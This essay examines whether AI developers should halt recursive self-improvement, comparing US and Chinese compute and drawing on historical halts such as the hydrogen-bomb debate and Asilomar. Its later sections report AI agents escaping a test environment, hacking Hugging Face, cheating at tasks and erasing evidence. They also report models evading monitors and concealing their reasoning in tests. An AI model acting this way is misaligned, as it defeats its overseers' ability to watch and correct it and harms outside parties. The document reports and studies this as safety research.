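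Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen China specialists in *How China Thinks About AI*. One of them, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. Yet he says they see themselves as "fast followers" who leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and expect to borrow the solutions. A fast follower is trying to stay close to the leader, and may have no plan for what to do if it takes the lead.

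### How far apart the computers are

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its computing power equals that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will reach the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028. In November, Epoch AI put Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would give Colossus 2 the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

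DeepSeek itself has far less than Horinger. Citing minutes of the May meeting, Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that the company has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Liang said that the largest models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the best Chinese models use tens of billions. DeepSeek could not train a model that size even if it spent all of its new funding, more than 50 billion yuan, on computing power.

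China's own chip production will not close this gap soon. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying these ratios puts Nvidia's total computing output at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and roughly 100 times in 2028.

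Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, so the gap in the computing power available to them is smaller than domestic chip production alone would suggest. The United States could narrow it further by selling China more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If the American government allowed this and then cited Chinese competition as a reason not to pause, it would be responsible for a good part of that competition.

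### How much of China's progress is copying

One possible explanation for how Chinese companies are only months behind with so much less computing power is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this to Claude on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar complaints. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported.

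The dispute is partly about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters in November that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, whereas two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Brookings calls it "likely only a partial factor", because distillation has limits and Chinese labs publish real innovations that American AI leaders acknowledge. Liang also told investors that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling training data, which suggests that the company could not get everything it needed from Claude's answers.

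But distillation is only one form of copying. A follower also reads the leader's papers, hires people who know its methods and, perhaps most usefully, learns which ideas are worth trying. DeepSeek turned to reasoning models and then to agents after American companies had shown that both worked. This evidence is compatible with copying accounting for anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths of Chinese progress, and the upper half of that range seems more likely.

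The lead is almost as uncertain. AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months. According to the minutes, DeepSeek put its own lag at 12 to 18 months and hoped to cut it to between three and six. Liang had a reason to overstate the lag, since he was explaining why he needed money for chips, though founders don't usually exaggerate how far behind they are. Another Chinese company may also be less far behind than DeepSeek. Comparisons of published models probably understate the lead, since American companies hold stronger models back.

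The table uses the middle of each estimate, 6 and 15 months, and Gan's formula for a follower that copies part of its progress. It assumes the follower was keeping pace until the leader halted and continues its own research at the same rate. The average catch-up pace is the lead divided by the time the follower needs to cover it.

| Share of the follower's progress that was copying | Average catch-up pace | Time to draw level from 6 months behind | Time to draw level from 15 months behind |
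|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 7 months | 17 months |
| 50% | 0.7 | 8 months | 21 months |
| 80% | 0.5 | 12 months | 30 months |

If every American company halted, a Chinese company would probably need between seven months and two and a half years to reach the point where they stopped. If the Chinese company responded by doubling its research, the estimates in the middle row would fall from 8 months to 5 and from 21 months to 12. For the United States as a country, the claim that "they will build it if we don't" is therefore false for next month, though it may well be true for 2028.

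### Whether Anthropic is alone

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, and later the Future of Life Institute, singled out Anthropic for racing to recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic has said more about RSI than its main competitors have, but they want it too.

Qian reports that Sam Altman is aiming for OpenAI to have fully automated AI build its own next generation in 2028. Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests algorithms, had sped up part of the computation behind Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%. The gain was small, but it meant Google was using Gemini to speed up Gemini's own training well before Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. SpaceXAI's hardware is the clearest reason to count it as a racer. With Colossus 2, it could run more automated researchers than almost anyone else once it had a model good enough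 to do the research.

Their models are close as well. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on its index of benchmarks, although Fable scored 17 points higher on tasks from Epoch's own work. The gap can be roughly converted into time using the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of paid freelance projects that an AI agent completes as well as a professional would. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, so the best score had doubled about every three months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same table, which put it one doubling, or about three months, behind. OpenAI had a newer model by then, so the real gap was probably smaller.

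A little evidence also suggests that no company is holding back a model far better than the published ones. In October, internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, and the companies announced the results within days of each other. Liang, who competes with both, told his investors in May that Anthropic's advantage in coding agents was small and would soon be gone.

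A lead of zero to three months leaves Anthropic with a real rival, so neither it nor OpenAI can fairly be called a lone racer. Anthropic's promise to delay development while it has a significant lead may therefore require very little of it now. The only rivals the United States government has to worry about are the Chinese companies, which are further behind.

### How believing in a race can start one

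Thompson often hears people in AI argue that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. If officials in Beijing reason the same way about America, both countries will race even though both would have preferred to pause.

The assurance game described earlier, with 3 for pausing together, 1 for pausing alone and 2 for racing, shows how little it takes. If *q* is the chance that the other side is racing, pausing is worth

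3 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 3 − 2*q*,

which is more than 2 only while *q* is below one half. Suppose that Washington puts *q* at 60% when China is not in fact racing. Washington races. Beijing sees this and races too. The Americans who said that China was racing can now point to proof, although their own decision produced it, and a mistaken fear of a German atomic bomb had helped to launch the Manhattan Project in much the same way.

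The result depends on how bad it is to be left behind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real but that he doubts AI would give China a decisive advantage. If he is right, pausing while the other side races might be worth 1.8 instead of 1. A country should then keep pausing until it is 83% sure that the other is racing. Describing AI as a winner-take-all contest therefore makes a race more likely, even if neither side changes its estimate of the other's intentions.

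Some of this seems to have happened already. OpenAI told the US government that China was "determined to overtake us by 2030" when ChinaTalk could find no clear evidence that Chinese leaders expected AGI soon. American chip controls, which rest partly on the fear of a Chinese lead, gave Beijing a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and people now cite that industry as evidence of a race. The controls may also have made a race less likely, if Qian is right that scarce chips have steered Chinese researchers towards robots. Beliefs about China can't fully explain the pursuit of AGI in either country, because companies in both would want the profits even if the other country did not exist.

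Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants for it. Chinese leaders have given some hints about whether they would slow down. The Straits Times (2026) reports, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that Chinese officials have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. In a July speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xi said that AI must always remain "under human control". In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals of its own and threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

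jacquesthibs cautions that readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that it does not call for slowing down. Still, it weakens the third step in the reasoning Thompson describes. People who say that China will never slow down are claiming to know something that the Chinese leadership may not have decided.

### What a Chinese race would look like

ChinaTalk proposed two signs that China had begun to race: a radical centralisation of resources and a change of tone in public statements. Tone is the less useful sign, because Chinese labs can work on recursive self-improvement without using the term, and founders can use the term to attract investors. Changes in how labs use chips, staff and finished models would be harder to fake, though each could have a cause other than racing.

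| Sign of a race | Position in 2026 | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The state gathers chips into one or two giant clusters | Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity | Less waste |
| The leading labs merge or share one project | Liang thinks China has too many labs and expects three or four to survive | Falling profits |
| Labs stop publishing their best models and methods | Most leading models are free to download | Security, or a wish to charge for them |
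| Beijing buys every foreign chip it can | It has limited imports of the H200 | A shortage of chips for ordinary customers |

Two of these have begun to change slightly. Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Beijing may have started to treat them as strategic assets, or it may fear their use in cyberattacks, which is why Anthropic restricted Mythos. The new Five-Year Plan also gives central planners more say over where data centres go. DigiChina's *Forum* explains this as an attempt to stop local officials from wasting money on sites with too little electricity or demand. That is not a crash programme, but the same powers would be useful for one.

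Several signs together would be much stronger evidence that a government is racing than any one of them. A government might merge its labs to save money, or hide its best models because it fears cyberattacks, but neither motive alone would explain both.

A leader that had halted would also need to notice in time if a rival started racing. New data centres give plenty of warning because they take many months to build and satellites can see their cooling equipment, but reassigning existing chips gives almost no warning. If Beijing gave DeepSeek the Horinger site, DeepSeek would have about five times its current computing power, and the site would look the same in satellite images.

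## Past cases of stopping or going on alone

The Manhattan Project, begun partly out of a mistaken fear of a German bomb, is a clear example of a one-sided race. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay comparing nuclear history with AGI, dates Germany's decision against a full-scale bomb project to June 1942. German planners thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme either, so the Americans were racing alone, though they didn't know this for more than two years.

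### The atomic bomb after the German threat had gone

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. He had joined to stop Hitler from being the only one with a bomb. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, describes how he came to leave. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

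The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he later asked them why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the bomb would work and wanted to put off the debate about its use until after the test. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral worries and were content to let others decide.

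His departure also could not have influenced anyone. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of spying, conceded that it was worthless, and still insisted that he keep his reasons secret. The official story was that he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Rotblat wrote this forty years later, after a career of campaigning against nuclear weapons, so he may have been a little harsh on his colleagues, but the dates are not in doubt. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, with much help from spies inside the American project.

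*Are you really in a race?* suggests that without the fear of Germany the bomb might have arrived a decade later. That is speculative, and in 1942 the fear was reasonable. Rotblat stayed until late 1944 because he thought the Germans might find a shortcut, according to an interview with him quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. The project's behaviour after the news is harder to excuse, because the leading side had lost its original reason for racing and carried on for other reasons, some of which it had held all along.

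An AI company would probably have more trouble keeping a resignation quiet than the Manhattan Project did. But its researchers may have less time to think, because finding out whether recursive self-improvement works may itself be the dangerous part. A Manhattan Project scientist who wanted to see the test first could still argue afterwards about whether to drop the bomb.

The Americans made a similar mistake about missiles. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within about three years. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the Americans had about forty. American analysts had earlier underestimated the Soviets, expecting their first atomic bomb to take a decade. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) therefore cautions that some sprints are justified, and recommends gathering intelligence vigorously and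 assessing it soberly.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. All eight members at the meeting opposed the effort, although they judged that a concerted attempt had a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

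In 1949, the eight members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee who opposed developing the hydrogen bomb disagreed about whether the United States should renounce it unconditionally. Six wanted the country to commit itself never to build the bomb, whatever the Soviets did. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and would have made the American commitment depend on the Soviet response. The present disagreement over whether to restrain AGI development unilaterally or conditionally is much the same.

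The six also addressed the objection that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. They wrote that American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviets, and that it was far from certain the Soviets could build one within ten years. If the Soviets did build and use one, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Fermi and Rabi added that even without inspectors, the United States could probably detect a test. The same report urged more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the committee was not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

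None of them had the power to stop the work. Even the Commission told President Truman that it could not settle the question, according to the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. By the usual account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon, and decided when they said yes. Fermi, who had called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", later worked on it.

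The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York reviewed the committee's report after it was declassified and found its opposition to the bomb basically correct, even though he had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's circle would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity.

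Both could be right. The United States could probably have waited safely, because it had far more atomic bombs and could have started in earnest once it detected a Soviet test. Its restraint probably would not have stopped the Soviets. People who argue about whether an AI leader should stop often fail to separate whether it could safely wait from whether its restraint would stop others.

Neither safeguard carries over well to AI. A training run produces no seismic signal or fallout that other countries could detect. Nuclear weapons might deter a government from using advanced AI against its enemies, but they could not deter a system that had escaped its makers' control.

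### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) traces what followed through American government records. The Soviets had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so Moscow gave up little by making the offer. President Eisenhower was furious. He went ahead with the American series and enlarged it in case he decided to stop testing afterwards.

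In August Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing at the end of October. Both countries then hurried to test as much as they could. The Soviets dropped their own halt after about six months and carried out 17 tests in September and October, then two more in early November. Eisenhower, who remarked that there had been "more testing than thinking", chose to overlook the last two.

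An announced date for an AI pause might well have the same effect, with companies starting their largest training runs just before it.

The moratorium then lasted 34 months while the two sides negotiated a permanent ban. The talks failed over verification. In 1958 American scientists believed that seismographs could detect explosions above about 5 kilotons. Data from their last tests showed that the true limit was nearer 20 kilotons, so a test the size of the Hiroshima bomb might go unnoticed. The Americans therefore wanted many more inspections, but the Soviets wanted at most three a year.

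In April 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviets were unlikely to have tested nuclear weapons in secret during the moratorium, because they would have suffered too much politically if caught. But the next month an official in Kennedy's White House argued that the main military reason to resume testing was the growing risk that the Soviets would test in secret. Fear of cheating helped end the moratorium, although as far as anyone knows there was little or no cheating.

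By then each government was mainly trying to make the other look responsible for the collapse. After a bitter summit in Vienna and a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

The halt also covered only testing, not the rest of the arms race. When the formal American commitment lapsed at the end of 1959, Eisenhower promised in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* to give notice before any new test, but also to continue an "active program of weapon research". Anthropic's postponed training run has the same weakness of covering only part of the race.

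Still, the failure was useful because fallout from the new tests alarmed the public, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits that alarm with finally forcing an agreement. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which countries could easily detect from outside. It left out underground tests, the issue that had wrecked the earlier talks. Governments that can't verify a halt to all AI research could similarly start with what they can see, such as very large data centres, though the most worrying work might then move to smaller ones.

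### Biological weapons

President Nixon gave up biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without asking for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks and closed its offensive programme. This is the closest of the five cases to a leader stopping alone, because the United States was ahead in the field, or at least the Soviets believed it was.

Secret American trials had shown that the biological weapons Nixon gave up could kill on a huge scale, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. The review suggests that officials feared such weapons would become a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon wanted to persuade other countries that they weren't worth having. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it would gain if nobody had biological ones. Nixon was also under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam.

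The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned the weapons worldwide but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, became one of its three official custodians, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview from 1999, describes how an organisation called Biopreparat hid the work behind apparently civilian drug and biotechnology companies. Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years, which was cheap compared with nuclear weapons. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agents such as plague, anthrax and smallpox.

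In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the real scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from defectors, starting in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed since the Biological Weapons Convention began, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*.

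The Soviets were motivated partly by a mistaken belief. According to *Are you really in a race?*, they thought that the Americans were ahead and assumed that the Americans would cheat too. If so, a leader that stops should also want to prove that it has stopped, even when nobody has promised anything in return. If an AI company halts in secret, its rivals may keep racing because they think it is still building.

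Opponents of a unilateral halt can fairly cite this case, since the follower took advantage of the leader's restraint. But the United States did not lose the Cold War as a result, and it did not restart its own programme when it found out about the follower's. Nuclear weapons made the gap tolerable. A leader in AI that believed AGI would decide everything could not ignore a similar discovery.

### Gene splicing and Asilomar

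In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species. The first people to stop work on it did so alone. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. A colleague warned that the bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg's group, then among the leaders in the field, called off the experiment.

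Others passed Berg's group two years later. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with two scientists from outside the group, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, to clone animal genes in bacteria in the summer of 1973. They used frog genes instead of a tumour virus, so Berg's restraint did at least steer the first experiment towards something safer, but the technique was now available to everyone.

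Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would make bacteria resistant to new antibiotics or give them genes from animal viruses. The moratorium lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed to let most of the work resume under strict safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976.

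Many scientists protested against the recombinant DNA moratorium, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says that it was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees. Berg organised the moratorium, and nobody inspected the laboratories, so it is safer to say that there were no known breaches. The moratorium did not bind the military. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* reports that the Soviet Union had already begun a weapons programme using recombinant DNA, called FERMENT. The organisers at Asilomar had kept military uses off the agenda.

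The feared accidents never happened. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments since then without a documented danger to public health. James Watson later regretted signing the letter and campaigned against regulation. But nobody knew in 1974 whether the experiments were safe, so it was worth waiting seven months to check.

The rules came under strain once researchers could make money from the work. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, and several groups raced to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for genes that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February and kept working with the clones for weeks before destroying them. An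 observer there reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

The strictest rules applied to natural human genes, so Genentech legally avoided them by building an artificial insulin gene, and it won the race. The shift from an admired moratorium to commercial competition took about three years.

### Why some halts lasted

| Case | Military value | Could someone cheat unseen? | Parties that mattered | Did those who wanted to stop control the work? | What happened |
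|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Very high | Yes | One | No | One scientist left and the work went on |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | High | Research yes, a large test no | Two | No, they only advised | Both countries built it |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | High | Smaller underground tests | Three | Yes | A 34-month halt, then a partial ban |
| Biological weapons, from 1969 | Low for a nuclear power | Yes | Two main ones | Yes | The American halt lasted, but the Soviets cheated |
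| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Little recognised in the West | Yes | Dozens of laboratories | Yes | A seven-month halt, then rules |

Control of the work matters most in starting a halt. Rotblat could only resign and Oppenheimer's committee could only advise, and the work continued. Eisenhower and Nixon could order a halt, and Berg could persuade colleagues who ran their own laboratories. In an AI company today, the chief executive can order a halt, as Nixon could. Most of the worried researchers can only resign, as Rotblat did, though the work could slow considerably if enough of them left at once.

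It also helps if the people stopping think they are giving up little. Nixon had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and the biologists expected to resume within a year. As the Berlin crisis grew, nuclear testing looked more valuable and the test moratorium weakened.

Having fewer parties does not necessarily make a halt easier to keep. Dozens of laboratories kept to the DNA moratorium, but three governments could not keep theirs. The biologists knew one another, depended on the same journals and public funders, and had a meeting planned to decide what to do next. The governments were enemies, and their only agreed way to end the halt was a treaty they could not negotiate.

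The Soviets hid a vast biological programme, which helped the American halt survive because the Americans didn't know about it. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed partly from suspicion, although nobody seems to have hidden a significant test.

The three halts that began with one party drew three different responses. The Americans finished their tests before joining the Soviet halt of 1958. The Soviets signed a treaty after Nixon's decision and then broke it. Other biologists overtook Berg's group, then joined a wider moratorium when its leaders asked. So it is too confident to claim either that others will never follow a halt or that they will follow the example, and history alone can't settle the "no difference" argument. The Manhattan Project is the only case in which a party with no rival close behind badly wanted to finish its project, and it did.

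### Money and speed

Four of the five cases involved government-funded weapons, so presidents did not have to worry about a halt lowering a company's share price. The exception is gene splicing, where commercial pressure was just beginning. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work on later disputes, partly because economic self-interest had become so strong. Frontier AI companies already have paying customers and outside investors, so their situation is closer to the insulin race of 1977 than to the moratorium of 1974.

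Those people also had more time. Truman took three months to decide on a weapon that was years away. The Soviet proposal of 1958 took seven months to become a moratorium, which the lack of verification took more than two years to weaken. The DNA moratorium delayed a few experiments by seven months. At its recent pace, the best AI score on the Remote Labor Index quadruples in that time. If recursive self-improvement goes faster still, a company could develop several generations of models while a government made one decision like Truman's.

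An AI developer can also restart more quickly than a nuclear testing program. When the Americans resumed nuclear tests in September 1961, they had so little notice that the first series was poorly instrumented and they learned little from it. A developer with a saved copy of its model needs far less preparation, so it loses less by trying a halt, but a rival gets less warning when the halt ends.

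## Who would see the threshold crossed, and who must then act

A rule that a developer must stop when recursive self-improvement (RSI) begins works only if someone can tell that it has begun. Partial RSI becomes full RSI gradually, inside a company, on servers that outsiders can't inspect. Employees are likely to notice first, but few could stop it. The officials who could order a halt would probably learn of it late, and mostly from the company.

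### Signs that AI is building AI

The share of a company's code that AI writes is the easiest thing to measure, but at Anthropic it has passed 90% and can't rise much further. The volume of code isn't a much better indicator. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but some of that may be wordier code, or tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

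The share of research decisions that AI makes is a more relevant measure, because full RSI is defined as the stage at which people make none of them. Anthropic's September figure, that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, is one such measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic does the counting itself, and it has to judge who made the decision when, for example, a researcher spends thirty seconds approving an experiment that Claude designed.

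A third method is to measure whether models are improving faster than before. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) tested this on four measures of ability by fitting several curves to past results and checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The cause may therefore have been a new technique that people devised, so faster improvement alone doesn't prove that AI is responsible for it.

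Anyone who watches only published models will also see the threshold crossed late. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. But he argues that this reading fails once the company's unreleased models are included.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's evaluators saw both kinds of model. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published the results on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

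The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, and the result depends on how the data are analyzed.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
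| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher thought hiring had contributed most, and that the staff as a whole did not agree on AI's share.

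The finding covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. It may not hold for messier work, such as choosing which problem to study. The evaluators also worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Most importantly, Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That concern is fair if rivals are close, but it would be a poor reason for a lone racer to redact evidence, because no other developer would be near enough to benefit.

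In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these polls very little weight, with good reason. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up.

Still, a number like 12 is compatible with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument can be put in three steps:

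1. Models improve through better methods, which add *s* to the yearly growth rate, and through more computing power, which adds *c*. To double the total while *c* stays the same, methods must contribute 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times as much as before. If the two used to contribute equally, that is 3 times. Allowing for uncertainty about the overall speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
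2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. If computing power for experiments matters as much as labour, the pace of discovery grows only with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. They also use up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the pace after several months might take a speed-up of about 10 times.

Cotra stresses that this is very rough. If she is about right, though, the pace of progress is a late signal, because by the time models are improving twice as fast, AI has already transformed the work of the people building them.

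### A threshold at exactly two

Anthropic's scaling policy of July 2026 has its own definition of dramatic acceleration. Overall progress must be, or soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause. In early November the company stated in the document for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had.

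The disagreement is over small differences in an uncertain number. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. A private version of the report added that it seemed plausible the true figure was above 2, Brinsa reports, and METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator stood at 1.97. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

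The choice of baseline could also determine whether Anthropic had reached 2. METR compared recent progress with a 19-month period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, whereas the company's policy calls for comparison with the *fastest* sustained rate. A faster baseline makes the same progress a smaller multiple. So Anthropic could argue in good faith that it had not reached 2, and Cotra that it had, and it would have been unclear whether a duty to halt at 2 applied.

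METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared 113 days after that date.

### Models that are harder to watch

Developers rely on monitors to check whether a model that is helping to design its successor is doing so honestly, which a measure of speed can't show. The monitor is typically a second AI that reads the first one's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans, and blocks anything harmful.

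Monitoring is becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when a tester asks them to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Other methods can't yet fully replace reading the reasoning. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

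These results come from tests, including some in which the model was told to misbehave, so they don't show that models are hiding anything in ordinary use. But they mean that a company could soon have less insight into its models at the stage when it most needs it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents tested this arrangement in practice when they broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026), they exchanged tens of thousands of messages about how to do their tasks, cheat at them and erase the evidence.

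*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The agents then escaped their enclosure, and whoever stopped them did so only after they had attacked another company. METR later investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

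The early warning reached people who could have acted on it, but no one had a duty to act. The investigators were lucky that the agents wrote so much down. If AISI is right about where models are heading, the next group of agents may write down less.

### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

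Dennis Thompson argued for judging individuals in an organisation by what they personally contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing, and blaming the organisation as a whole, which excuses each member. He was also suspicious of officials who plead that somebody else would have done the same. In later work he put more weight on deciding in advance who must oversee an organisation's procedures and fix them.

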